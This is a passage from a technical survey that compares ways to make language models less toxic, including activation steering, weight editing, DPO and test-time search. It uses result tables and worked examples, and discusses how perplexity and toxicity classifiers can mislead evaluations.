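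They compared this with DPO, trained on 24,576 pairs of texts, and with subtracting the probe's direction from the last layer's residual stream at every token. The subtracted vector is fixed, so a bias could replace it. They tested on 1,199 of the hardest prompts in RealToxicityPrompts and scored toxicity with Detoxify. Each cell gives toxicity, then the logarithm of perplexity on Wikipedia text, then F1, which measures word overlap with Wikipedia sentences (higher is better).

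| Model | Plain | Fixed vector | DPO | Activation edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545, 3.08, 0.193 | 0.310, 3.19, 0.191 | 0.210, 3.15, 0.195 | 0.203, 3.08, 0.183 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496, 1.94, 0.225 | 0.335, 2.72, 0.187 | 0.241, 2.69, 0.221 | 0.241, 1.96, 0.196 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488, 4.61, 0.231 | 0.260, 5.52, 0.228 | 0.245, 5.15, 0.228 | 0.216, 4.56, 0.210 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507, 1.76, 0.221 | 0.350, 2.23, 0.220 | 0.191, 2.01, 0.223 | 0.125, 1.77, 0.202 |

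The activation edit produced clearly less toxic text than DPO on Mistral and slightly less toxic text on Gemma. The two methods were about equal on the other two models. The fixed vector did worst on every model, though it acted on only one layer.

Whether the activation edit or DPO better preserved quality depends on the measure. The edit left perplexity almost unchanged, while DPO roughly doubled it on Llama (an increase of 0.75 in the logarithm). But the edit lowered F1 by 5% to 13%, and DPO hardly changed it. Yang and colleagues call the edit's F1 loss slight. It was larger at stronger settings, and on Llama, editing 80% of the units cut toxicity to 0.045 but lowered F1 by 17%. Yang and colleagues chose to edit 55% of the units because that gave the best balance in these results, which may make the edit look slightly better than it is.

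The method also works without a probe. In another version, Yang and colleagues took the toxic direction from the embeddings of ten words, five vulgar and five friendly (such as "hello" and "thanks"). This lowered toxicity to between 0.24 and 0.32, a smaller reduction than with the probe but close to DPO's on Gemma.

This activation edit could become a weight edit if the program sorts the units once, by their average activations, because multiplying a unit's activation by 0.99 has the same effect as multiplying its vector in the last MLP matrix by 0.99. If the program sorts the units again at every token, the factor switches between 0.99 and 1.01 with the sign of the activation, and no fixed matrix can reproduce the edit.

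### Choosing between the three approaches

The table compares toxification reversal, DeStein and ProFS as typical examples of the three approaches.

| | Online steering | Offline steering | Weight editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapts to the prompt | Yes, with a new direction at every token | No, the vectors are the same for every prompt | The directions are fixed, but the amount removed depends on the activation |
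| Extra cost per token | Two more sequences to process | A few additions per layer, or almost nothing as a bias | None |
| Preparation | Write two prefixes and tune two exponents | Collect example pairs, compute the vectors and tune the strength | Collect example pairs, compute the directions and edit the matrices |
| Data needed | No example texts | 20 to 40 pairs, selected from a larger set | 500 pairs, though 50 worked nearly as well |
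| Switching off or adjusting | Immediate, even for a single request | Immediate, unless the vectors are in the weights | Requires the old weights or a new edit |
| Access required | Weights and activations, whenever the model runs | The same, or the weights once for a bias | Weights and activations once, for the edit |
| Stays in a released model | No, users need the steering code too | Only as a bias | Yes |

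The preparation and data rows vary most within a category. For example, FGDILP needs far more preparation than toxification reversal, and task arithmetic needs more than ProFS.

Ostermann and colleagues consider reversibility especially important where safety is at stake, because operators may need to turn an adaptation on or off while the model is in use. They describe fine-tuning as hard to reverse and methods that leave the weights alone as easy to reverse. Some weight edits are easier to undo than others. Subtracting the added vector undoes a bias edit, but a projection destroys information, so only a saved copy can restore the old weights. In the example above, both columns of the edited matrix are multiples of (0.8, −0.6), and many other original matrices would have given the same result.

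A permanent edit is more practical for a developer who wants every copy of an open model to be less toxic, because people who download it need no special code. Steering works better for a service whose customers want different settings, such as a children's app and a tool for moderators who need to quote abuse.

Developers can also combine the approaches. *CausalDetox (2026)* identifies a small set of attention heads responsible for toxicity, then uses them both for steering with input-specific vectors and for fine-tuning that permanently removes toxic behaviour. It reports up to 5.34% greater toxicity reduction than the baseline methods.

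## Effects on fluency in a 2026 comparison of steering, prompting and fine-tuning

Most of the detoxification studies so far judged fluency by perplexity. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model rate each text's fluency. They compared three offline steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning. Steering reduced toxicity the most but was the worst way to make a model write about a chosen topic. In the topic experiments, perplexity did not correlate with the fluency ratings.

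### The two tasks and the judge

The study used Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters and SmolLM3 with 3 billion, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. In one task, the researchers tried to make the models write about each of 60 topics, such as carrots or golf, in response to neutral prompts like "Describe a place". In the other, they tried to make them less toxic on Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET), a 2024 set of prompts that provoke toxic text.

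| | Adding a topic | Reducing toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A sentence telling the model that it specializes in the topic | One of ten instructions to write politely or harmlessly |
| Fine-tuning | 400 sentences about the topic | 455 toxic openings with clean continuations |
| Steering | The same 400 sentences, contrasted with sentences about other topics | 356 toxic texts, contrasted with 379 clean ones |

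Mistral-7B generated the sentences for the topic task, and the texts for the toxicity task came from RealToxicityPrompts. For fine-tuning, the researchers used LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of added parameters. They chose the LoRA settings by testing them on the topic task, so those settings may not have been the best ones for toxicity.

A larger model, the instruction-tuned OLMo2-32B, then rated the texts from 0 to 2. To check this judge, the researchers rated 1,200 topic texts and 200 toxicity texts without knowing which method had produced them. They measured agreement with linear kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and a gap of two points counts twice as much as a gap of one. The judge's agreement with the researchers was 0.86 for toxicity, 0.78 for the presence of the topic, 0.62 for fluency and 0.46 for following the prompt. On 30 texts that all the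 raters scored, their average agreement with one another was 0.82. The judge is therefore about as reliable as a person on toxicity but somewhat less so on fluency.

The three steering methods were contrastive activation addition, ITI and Linear-AcT. Toxification reversal computes its direction from two prompts during generation, which none of these methods does. Macocco and colleagues mention one method that does, from a 2023 paper by Zou and others, but did not test it. Their results therefore apply to toxification reversal only indirectly.

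### ITI and Linear-AcT

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, designed inference-time intervention (ITI) to make models more truthful. They trained a linear probe on each attention head's output to tell true answers from false ones. In LLaMA-7B, many heads did no better than chance, but the best one was right 83.3% of the time. ITI steers only the most accurate heads, and changes the output $v$ of each to

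$$v^{\text{new}} = v + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the direction in which the probe's score rises fastest, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction, and $\alpha$ is the strength. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 2, the output moves by one unit. DeStein, by contrast, steers every head.

(Macocco and colleagues describe ITI's direction as tangent to the classifier's boundary. That must be a slip, because moving along the boundary would leave the classifier's score unchanged. The original method moves at right angles to it.)

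Adding a fixed vector can push some activations outside the range that the model normally produces. To avoid this, Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) proposed linear activation transport (Linear-AcT) in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*. The method adjusts each number in an activation separately.

1. It collects the values that the number takes on toxic texts and on clean texts.
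2. It sorts both lists and pairs the smallest toxic value with the smallest clean one, and so on up to the largest.
3. It fits a straight line, $T(a) = \omega a + \beta$, that turns the toxic values into their clean partners with the least squared error.

Suppose a number takes the values 2, 4 and 6 on toxic texts and 1, 2 and 3 on clean ones.

| | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic value | 2 | 4 | 6 |
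| Clean partner | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Fixed shift (subtract the difference in averages, 2) | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Linear-AcT ($\omega$ = 0.5, $\beta$ = 0) | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The fixed shift corrects the average but leaves two of the three values outside the clean range. Linear-AcT corrects both the average and the spread. A strength $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 sets how far each value moves towards its target, so at $\lambda = 0.5$ the value 6 becomes 4.5.

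(The published formula for $\omega$ divides by the spread of the clean values, but a least-squares fit needs the spread of the toxic ones. In this example, the printed version would give $\omega = 2$ and turn 2, 4 and 6 into −2, 2 and 6.)

Unlike toxification reversal, Linear-AcT corrects each layer before it fits its lines for the next, so each correction takes the earlier ones into account.

Linear-AcT scales and shifts each activation value, which is equivalent to applying a matrix and a bias, so it can be built into the model's weights without adding computation when the model runs. For toxicity, however, Rodríguez and colleagues usually leave a value unchanged if it falls outside the range they saw in the toxic texts, and a fixed matrix and bias cannot reproduce that exception.

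### Steering removed the most toxicity

All three steering methods removed more toxicity than prompting and fine-tuning did, often by a wide margin. The judge's average ratings ranked the combinations of model and method in almost the same order as a separate toxicity classifier did, so the result does not depend on the judge alone. Macocco and colleagues plot the scores without giving exact values, but Rodríguez and colleagues had earlier published figures for similar methods on two base models. Each table cell gives the share of toxic continuations on 1,000 RealToxicityPrompts prompts, the generated text's perplexity under Mistral-7B, and accuracy on MMLU, in that order.

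| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 4.2%, 6.68, 53.1% | 5.8%, 5.68, 65.3% |
| Activation addition | 4.0%, 6.67, 53.0% | 5.6%, 5.85, 65.5% |
| ITI | 0.7%, 7.44, 52.6% | 1.6%, 6.17, 64.7% |
| Fixed shift | 0.5%, 7.59, 51.6% | 1.4%, 6.36, 64.7% |
| Linear-AcT | 0.6%, 7.99, 51.3% | 1.4%, 6.28, 64.5% |

These figures are plain averages rather than worst cases. ITI and Linear-AcT both removed at least about three quarters of the toxic text. Linear-AcT did no better than a fixed shift fitted layer by layer in the same way, so correcting the spread of the activations seems to matter little for toxicity.

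The choice of prompts may partly explain why prompting did badly. Several of the ten instructions list what to avoid, for example "Do NOT use language that is toxic, racist, or sexist". Schick and colleagues warned that such sentences can lead a model toward the unwanted subject. Base models are also not trained to follow instructions. Macocco and colleagues acknowledge that better prompts might work better.

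A second comparison suggests that how prompting compares with steering depends on the kind of model. Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, tested prompting and several steering methods on RealToxicityPrompts. On the base model Gemma-2-2B, prompting lowered toxicity by 0.053, compared with 0.070 for contrastive activation addition in several layers and 0.119 for ITI. On the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, prompting lowered it by 0.110, nearly as much as contrastive activation addition (0.114).

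### Fluency ratings for topics, but not for detoxified text

Steering did much worse at adding topics. When it got a base model to write about the topic, fluency dropped sharply and the text often ignored the prompt. With Linear-AcT and the topic "carrot", SmolLM3 repeatedly wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". Prompting and fine-tuning produced more fluent text that was more clearly about the topic. Among the steering methods, contrastive activation addition had the best balance between fluency and adding the topic, even though several of the researchers had helped to develop Linear-AcT.

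Steering also became less effective on both tasks as the Qwen models got larger. Macocco and colleagues suggest that larger models may have stronger tendencies that are harder to change.

All the published fluency ratings come from the topic task, so the study shows that steering removes toxicity well but not how fluent the detoxified text is. Macocco and colleagues computed perplexity and word variety on the topic texts too, because the TET prompts by themselves tend to make a model's text monotonous and unnatural.

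Detoxification can harm fluency. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) describes steering Gemma-2-2B away from toxicity at a randomly chosen share of tokens. Perplexity and the repetition of short phrases rose as that share increased, and both were high when the method steered every token.

### Do instruction-tuned models resist steering?

Steering towards a topic failed on the instruction-tuned models. The topic ratings were barely higher than without steering, and most of the text was indistinguishable from the model's ordinary output. Given the prompt "Imagine a world", these models described a world well but left out the topic. Their fluency ratings were close to the maximum only because steering had changed so little.

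Toxicity usually still fell at least mildly, possibly because leaving out insults often does not compete with the user's request, whereas writing about carrots does. Macocco and colleagues do not test this or any other explanation.

*Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) reports similar results for topics on AxBench, a benchmark that combines ratings for topic, fluency and following the prompt into one score out of 2. On the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, prompting scored 0.73 and LoRA 0.64, but steering with the average difference scored only 0.18 and activation transport at most 0.19. FLAS, a newer method that moves activations along a flow instead of adding one vector, scored 1.02 on topics not used in training, compared with 0.76 for prompting. The poor results of steering on instruction-tuned models may therefore be limited to its simpler forms.

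Even simple steering works for some behaviours. ITI raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-7B, from 32.5% to 65.1%. In the CircuitSteer experiments, contrastive activation addition lowered toxicity more in the instruction-tuned Llama than in the base Gemma, but the two models also differ in many other ways.

Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, steered models towards explaining things by analogy. On the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, this raised a combined rating for analogies, fluency and relevance from 3.22 to 3.94 out of 5, while random vectors of the same length had no effect. Asking for an analogy without steering gave 4.54. The base versions of Gemma-2 hardly responded to the steering. Base versions of Qwen-2.5 responded to some extent, which Xu attributes to the instruction data in their original training.

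The two studies may contradict each other because they obtained their directions differently. Xu contrasted requests for a technical explanation with requests for an analogy, while Macocco and colleagues contrasted finished texts. A direction taken from requests may carry something like the instruction itself, which only a model that has learned to follow instructions would act on.

If so, methods that contrast two prompts could work better on instruction-tuned models than the 2026 comparison suggests. Toxification reversal is one such method, though its prefixes describe a text instead of requesting one. In Yi and colleagues' tests, toxification reversal clearly reduced the toxicity of Vicuna and Llama-2-chat when their replies were scored alone.

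### Why perplexity missed the repetition

Macocco and colleagues measured the generated text's perplexity under an unmodified model, OLMo2-13B, and its type-token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. They compared both with the fluency ratings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put things in the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation with the fluency ratings was 0 for perplexity and 0.81 for the type-token ratio.

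Some of their examples show how this can happen. The perplexities are from the study, and the ratios come from counting the words.

| Text | Perplexity | Type-token ratio |
|---|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", six times in a row | 4.29 | 3/18 = 0.17 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots and vitamin A | 5.15 | 14/24 = 0.58 |
| A fairy-tale sentence about a rabbit that dreamed of the sun | 17.47 | 19/21 = 0.90 |
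| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 | 6/7 = 0.86 |

The nonsense has the best perplexity of the four texts because a language model gives a high probability to each further repetition of a phrase that has appeared a few times. For example, if the first four tokens of a text each have a probability of 1/100 and the next sixteen each have 0.9, the perplexity falls from 100 after four tokens to 2.7 after twenty.

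Good writing can also have high perplexity if it is short or original. Fine-tuned models often wrote sentences like "Softly rustling fabric, like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer", which are fluent but hard to predict.

Topic steering is especially prone to repetition because it makes a few words more likely at every step. For example, Xu found that the analogy vector partly pointed towards the word "Imagine", and at high strengths the output collapsed. Removing that word's direction fixed the problem and shortened the vector by only 1% to 5%.

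A theoretical result is consistent with this, although it does not concern fluency. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that if a compact transformer predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence that it predicts wrongly despite giving it a very low perplexity.

The zero correlation between perplexity and fluency ratings probably understates how well perplexity tracks fluency within a single model. It was calculated from 48 averages, one for each of eight models under six conditions (no intervention and each of the five methods). Instruction-tuned models had high fluency ratings but also fairly high perplexity, because their texts were shorter and used more varied words. Pooling the models could therefore hide a tendency for perplexity to rise as fluency falls within each one. Most detoxification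 studies compare methods on the same model, where perplexity may be more informative.

The figure of 0.81 may also overstate how well the type-token ratio measures fluency. The judge's instructions name repetition as a reason to give a text the lowest fluency rating, so any measure of repetition was bound to agree with the ratings to some extent. The ratio also does not detect other faults. The garbled phrase with "nervousconfrontational" from Li and colleagues' rerun of toxification reversal has a perfect ratio because no word in it occurs twice.

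### Perplexity in the earlier detoxification studies

Both correlations come from adding topics, so applying them to detoxification is an inference. Steering away from toxicity doesn't push the model towards any one word, so it may cause less repetition. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, perplexity on this task rose with repetition instead of falling, which gives some reason to trust it more here.

Even so, a small gap in perplexity is poor evidence that one detoxified model writes better than another. The gap of 0.6 between toxification reversal and DExperts in Leong and colleagues' tests is almost no evidence, since their human raters saw no difference in fluency between toxification reversal and DAPT, where the gap was much larger. Very large increases are more informative, and the almost fivefold rise in the rerun on Llama-2-7B is hard to explain by an original writing style.

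A *fall* in perplexity needs the most caution because studies usually count it as a success. UniDetox's low perplexity, for example, came with less varied text, as we would expect if the models had become repetitive. Saadatinia and colleagues counted steering as preserving fluency if normalized perplexity was between 0.01 and 1.5, where 1 is the unsteered model's level. One method they tested on the instruction-tuned Llama passed with 0.34. A score that low could come from plain, fluent text or from the same phrase repeated again and again.

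The variety scores in earlier papers are helpful but differ from the type-token ratio. Macocco and colleagues computed the ratio for each text separately, whereas distinct-n is usually computed across all 25 continuations of a prompt. If a model wrote "I want to help" 25 times, every text would have a type-token ratio of 1, but distinct-1 would be 4/100, or 0.04. A low distinct-n can therefore mean either that individual texts are repetitive or that the model keeps giving the same fluent answer.

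Perplexity on human-written text, such as Wikipedia articles, does not have this flaw, because the edited model cannot improve its score by repeating itself. It measures how well a model still predicts ordinary language, but a model that does this well can still write badly when it continues from its own output. Rodríguez and colleagues chose the steering strengths that gave the least toxicity while raising Wikipedia perplexity by less than 1. That rule guards against general damage to the model, but it might not exclude a setting that makes the model repeat itself after a toxic prompt.

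## Comparing fluency at equal toxicity, and the limits of toxicity classifiers

Any steering method looks fluent at low strength because it leaves most of the model's text unchanged, including the toxic parts. A fair comparison of two methods adjusts their strengths until their outputs are equally toxic, then compares fluency. Few detoxification studies do this, and those that do still rely on a classifier to measure toxicity.

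### Two invented curves

Suppose researchers steer one model with two methods at three strengths each. Each cell gives the share of toxic texts, then perplexity.

| Strength | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain model) | 40%, 12 | 40%, 12 |
| 1 | 32%, 12.4 | 20%, 13 |
| 2 | 20%, 14 | 10%, 15 |
| 3 | 10%, 18 | 5%, 19 |

B is the better method because it has lower perplexity at equal toxicity. At 20% toxicity, B's perplexity is 13 and A's is 14, and at 10% the gap grows to 15 against 18. A has lower perplexity at every strength only because a strength of 1 means a weaker push for A than for B, so comparing the methods at equal strength would make A seem more fluent.

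Different methods rarely have measured points at exactly the same toxicity. If a third method reaches 15% toxicity with a perplexity of 15, we have to estimate A's perplexity at 15% from its neighbouring points. Linear interpolation gives 16, and interpolating on the logarithm of toxicity gives 15.7.

Matching is unnecessary when one method has both lower toxicity and lower perplexity, as DeStein did against toxification reversal on GPT-2 Large.

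### One steering vector or many

*One Vector or Many?* (Makarov, October 2026) tested, at equal toxicity, whether a set of steering vectors works better than a single one. It used two base models, Gemma-2-2B and IBM's Granite-3.1-2B. The single vector was the average difference between the model's activations on 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean comments, and it was added at one middle layer.

The rival method, CHaRS, sorts the toxic and the clean activations into clusters. It then pairs the clusters by optimal transport, which moves one distribution onto another with the least total movement. Each toxic cluster gets its own shift, and each token is shifted by a mixture of these, weighted towards the nearest clusters.

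Makarov proves that the average of the shifts, weighted by cluster size, always equals the single vector. Suppose each activation is one number, and 75% of the toxic activations are 4 and 25% are 8, while 75% of the clean activations are 1 and 25% are 9. The toxic average is 5 and the clean average is 3, so the single vector is 3 − 5 = −2.

| Pairing | Shift of the cluster at 4 | Shift of the cluster at 8 | Weighted average |
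|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1, and 8 to 9 | −3 | +1 | −2 |
| Both to the clean average, 3 | −1 | −5 | −2 |

Using many vectors can therefore give a different result from using one only if tokens receive the shifts in proportions that differ from the cluster sizes. With the default settings in the published CHaRS code, the proportions hardly differ, and CHaRS behaved like the single vector. Makarov then built a "selective" version with 32 clusters, fitted on individual tokens, which assigns each token mainly to its nearest clusters.

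The models continued 3,000 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts for up to 50 tokens, always choosing the most likely token. Makarov scored toxicity with toxic-bert, a model in the Detoxify package, and measured median perplexity with Qwen2.5-1.5B. To compare perplexity at equal toxicity, Makarov ran the single vector at strengths up to 6 and interpolated its perplexity, on a logarithmic scale, at the toxicity the selective version reached.

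Comparing the two methods at equal toxicity reversed the fluency result. At strength 3 on Granite, the selective version left 61% less toxicity than the single vector but had 17% higher perplexity. The single vector needed a strength of about 4.4 to get toxicity that low, and the selective version's perplexity was 12.5% lower than the single vector's at that strength.

The size of this advantage depends on the classifier used to match toxicity. The table shows the selective version's perplexity relative to the single vector's, at strength 3.

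| Toxicity matched with | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|
| toxic-bert | −7.2% | −12.5% |
| A classifier trained on offensive tweets | −5.5% | −3.2% |
| A classifier trained on ToxiGen, a dataset of implicit hate speech | −4.1% | −7.1% |
| JEV, a commercial model that answers yes/no questions about a text | −4.8% | −6.4% |

Every figure favours the selective version, but treating tokens differently may not be the reason. A nearly constant vector built from the same clusters also left about 30% less toxicity than the ordinary single vector, so a better direction may be enough to explain the improvement. Makarov chose the settings partly from pilot runs on the test prompts and used no human raters.

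The study also found that steering still works after quantization, which compresses a model's weights to save memory. With weights stored in eight or four bits, the selective version still removed 88% to 92% of the toxicity at strength 3. Vectors fitted on the full model also worked on the four-bit one without refitting. Without steering, quantization made Granite 12% more toxic, so a developer who tests the full model but releases a quantized one may underestimate its toxicity.

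### Steering one layer or all of them

Toxification reversal and DeStein steer every layer. Makarov compared three methods applied at every layer (CHaRS, Linear-AcT and a plain difference in averages) with the selective version applied at a single layer. On Gemma, none of the three produced more fluent text than the selective version at equal toxicity.

On Granite, the fluency results depended on the classifier used to match toxicity. With toxic-bert, the single-layer version was more fluent than CHaRS and the plain difference at full strength, and more fluent than Linear-AcT at half strength. With JEV, none of the differences in fluency was significant. However, steering every layer produced slightly less repetitive text.

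Full-strength steering at every layer also made the models worse at predicting harmless human writing. On 1,000 non-toxic passages from RealToxicityPrompts, it raised the steered model's own perplexity by 24% to 26% on Gemma and by 12% on Granite. Earlier papers reported increases of 1.5% to 7.2% for Gemma on Wikipedia text. The choice of text may explain part of the gap. The comments used to fit the vectors come from Wikipedia's discussion pages, so these methods may raise perplexity less on Wikipedia than on other text, though Makarov did not test this.

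Toxification reversal was not in the comparison, so these figures are at most a reason to measure its effect on ordinary text too.

Comparing fluency at equal toxicity can still mislead when the text becomes incoherent. With one setting from the CHaRS code, the selective version at strength 3 produced strings such as "of the. the. of the". On Gemma, raising the strength from 2 to 3 cut the share of distinct four-word sequences from 0.79 to 0.53, yet median perplexity fell from 7.0 to 6.5 (lower is better). Incoherent text also scores as less toxic because it contains few insults. Both scores can therefore improve as the text becomes more repetitive, so a separate count of repeated phrases is needed to catch the failure.

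### Do the safeguards for fluency work?

One common safeguard restores an activation's original length after steering, a step that had lowered perplexity somewhat in Leong and colleagues' tests.

*A Coin Flip Per Token* (July 2026) reports a much larger benefit on Gemma-2-2B, with perplexity falling from about 82 to 30 and repetition falling by two thirds. But the experiment combined restoring the length with two other safeguards, a cap on how far an activation could lie along the steering direction and a penalty on words the model had already used, so it is unclear how much restoring the length contributed. The comparison also leaves out toxicity, and the cap can weaken the steering, so some of the recovered fluency may come from steering less.

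The paper's main proposal is to steer a random share of the tokens. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering half of them kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity. On Gemma, steering a random 29% of tokens lowered the toxicity score by 0.193, while steering only the opening 27% lowered it by 0.230. At smaller shares, random steering did slightly better. The Gemma results are some evidence that toxification reversal could stop early and save computation.

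It is less clear whether sparse steering preserves fluency better at equal toxicity. The strength per token was the same whatever share of tokens was steered, so steering fewer tokens also meant steering less overall. The natural comparison is with weaker steering at every token that reaches the same toxicity, but the paper does not make it.

CircuitSteer (Saadatinia et al., August 2026) is meant to preserve fluency by choosing directions that are consistent across layers. It uses sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that break an activation down into a few active "features", each with its own direction.

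1. The method finds pairs of features in neighbouring steered layers that are active on the same text and point in similar directions.
2. It keeps the pairs that occur more often in toxic text than in clean text.
3. At each layer, it averages the directions of the remaining features into one steering vector.

Saadatinia and colleagues chose the steering strength that reduced toxicity most within their perplexity limits, which allowed up to 1.5 times the plain model's perplexity. This rule limits fluency loss but doesn't equalize toxicity across methods. On Gemma-2-2B with RealToxicityPrompts, CircuitSteer lowered toxicity by 0.113 at a normalized perplexity of 1.32. ITI did slightly better on both measures, lowering toxicity by 0.119 at a perplexity of 1.12, but 50 toxic prompts are too few to separate the two methods on toxicity.

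CircuitSteer's advantage is its stability. Contrastive activation addition reduced toxicity more, by 0.232, when it steered the same four layers of Gemma, but only two of the seven strengths tried kept perplexity within the limit, whereas all seven did with CircuitSteer. On harmless prompts, CircuitSteer raised median perplexity from 27.5 to 30.4, compared with 41.8 or more for contrastive activation addition at one layer. However, this comparison used the same nominal strength for vectors that may differ in length, so contrastive activation addition may simply have changed the activations more.

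The method's central requirement, that directions agree, did not clearly help with toxicity. Without it, the method reduced toxicity on Gemma by 0.088 with a normalized perplexity of 0.97, compared with 0.075 and 1.06 for the full method at the same strength. The requirement mattered more for sycophancy, where only the full method stayed within the perplexity limit on Gemma.

The method slightly reduced the models' other abilities. At a strong setting, MMLU accuracy fell by about three points on both Gemma and Llama-3.1-8B, and accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell by about two. The method also worked on the much larger Qwen3.5-27B, where the strongest setting lowered toxicity by 0.451 with perplexity slightly below the plain model's. Contrastive activation addition at several layers lowered toxicity by 0.417 on Qwen, but the paper doesn't report the perplexity for that result.

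### Searching for a harmless continuation

*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, February 2026) presents TIDE, a method that does not use steering vectors. TIDE adjusts the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens at the model's input, and uses a toxicity scorer to guide the adjustments.

1. The model continues the prompt, and the scorer rates the continuation.
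2. The method adds small random noise to the prompt's vectors, several times over, and has the model write a continuation from each version for the scorer to rate.
3. From the changes in score, it estimates which direction lowers toxicity and moves the prompt's vectors that way.
4. It repeats this until a continuation scores below 0.5, or stops after ten rounds.

The estimate in step 3 is

$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Phi(X+\mu U_i)-\Phi(X)}{\mu}\,U_i$$

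where $X$ holds the prompt's vectors, $\Phi$ is the toxicity of the resulting text, $U_i$ is random noise and $\mu$ sets its size. Suppose $X$ has two numbers, the text scores 0.70 and $\mu$ is 0.1. Noise of (1, 0) lowers the score to 0.64, and noise of (0, 1) raises it to 0.72. Then $g$ is the average of (−0.6, 0) and (0, 0.2), which is (−0.3, 0.1). Moving against $g$ increases the first number and decreases the second.

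Saglam and Kalogerias compared TIDE directly with toxification reversal and DeStein on GPT-2 Large. They ran the older methods at their default settings, with three continuations per prompt and sampling that nearly always picks the most likely token. Each cell shows the highest toxicity score among the three continuations, averaged over prompts, followed by perplexity under GPT-2 XL. AttaQ and BOLD are two sets of prompts that provoke much less toxicity.

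| Method | Hardest RealToxicityPrompts | AttaQ | BOLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.591, 4.13 | 0.179, 3.36 | 0.059, 4.80 |
| Toxification reversal | 0.334, 6.63 | 0.110, 4.74 | 0.040, 7.62 |
| DeStein | 0.116, 8.72 | 0.055, 5.77 | 0.020, 7.22 |
| TIDE | 0.156, 5.53 | 0.108, 3.44 | 0.038, 4.77 |

TIDE has lower toxicity and lower perplexity than toxification reversal on every dataset, although the difference in toxicity is tiny on AttaQ and BOLD. DeStein beats toxification reversal on both measures only on BOLD. In the remaining comparisons, DeStein removed more toxicity than the other method but had higher perplexity. Because each method ran at only one strength, we can't tell which would be more fluent at equal toxicity.

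TIDE also has an unusual advantage in this test because the same classifier, Perspective, guided its search and scored the result. A low Perspective score is therefore nearly the condition for ending the search. As a check, the researchers rescored the text with Detoxify, but they published that comparison only against RAD, a method that uses a trained reward model to choose words. On GPT-2 Large at similar perplexity, TIDE's toxicity was 25% lower than RAD's according to Perspective but only 6% lower according to Detoxify.

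A simpler baseline is also missing. TIDE uses eight noisy versions per round, so the model writes at least nine continuations before TIDE makes its first move. Sampling nine ordinary continuations and keeping the one with the lowest toxicity score might achieve much of the same effect, at least when sampling allows more variety.

TIDE took 4.4 seconds per prompt on GPT-2 Large and 9.0 on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.6 and 1.0 for RAD. TIDE requires no training of its own, but it needs a scorer every time the model generates a response.

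### When the scorer changes

Perspective's scores for the same text can change over time. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts and found about half as many toxic prompts as the original scoring had. Between 2020 and February 2023, roughly 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way. The most toxic quarter of the sentences shrank from 25,000 to 5,228.

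Toxicity scores could shift within months. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored text from 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark that had been running for less than half a year. The share of text scored as toxic changed for 13 models, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd on the same text. For UDDIA, a detoxification method published a few months earlier, expected maximum toxicity dropped from 33.2% to 23.6%. Rescoring can also change the ranking of methods, since UDDIA now looked worse relative to the others and DAPT looked better.

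This makes comparisons unfair whenever a paper copies baseline scores from older work, because the newest method is scored more leniently. Rescoring only the continuations isn't enough. If the prompts keep their 2020 labels, the "toxic" group includes thousands of prompts that the newer version rates as harmless, and every model looks safer than it would on the prompts that are still rated toxic. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to rescore everything, publish the generated text and record the date of scoring. Saglam and Kalogerias reran and rescored their baselines for this reason.

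After Perspective closes at the end of 2026, nobody will be able to follow this advice with the original tool. Old figures will remain comparable only within the study that produced them. Researchers who kept their generated texts can rescore them with an open classifier, whose weights stay fixed. The scorer that Leong and colleagues trained to imitate Perspective also stayed fixed, but so did any errors it had learned.

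Even with a fixed classifier, measured toxicity depends on which classifier is chosen. In Makarov's tests, the rank correlation between toxic-bert and the other three scorers was between 0.69 and 0.81 on unsteered text. On Gemma at strength 3, the selective version left 39% less toxicity than the single vector when measured by toxic-bert, 9% less by the tweet classifier and 21% less by the ToxiGen classifier, a difference that was not significant. Toxic-bert was trained on comments from the same source as the steering vectors, so the vectors may have removed exactly what it detects, mostly swearing and slurs. All four scorers rated continuations without their prompts, so they could miss text that is toxic only in context.

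### Text by and about minorities

Toxicity classifiers make systematic errors. Many flag harmless sentences that contain words for minority groups because they have learned to associate those words with abusive comments. They can also flag harmless sentences written in dialects such as African-American English.

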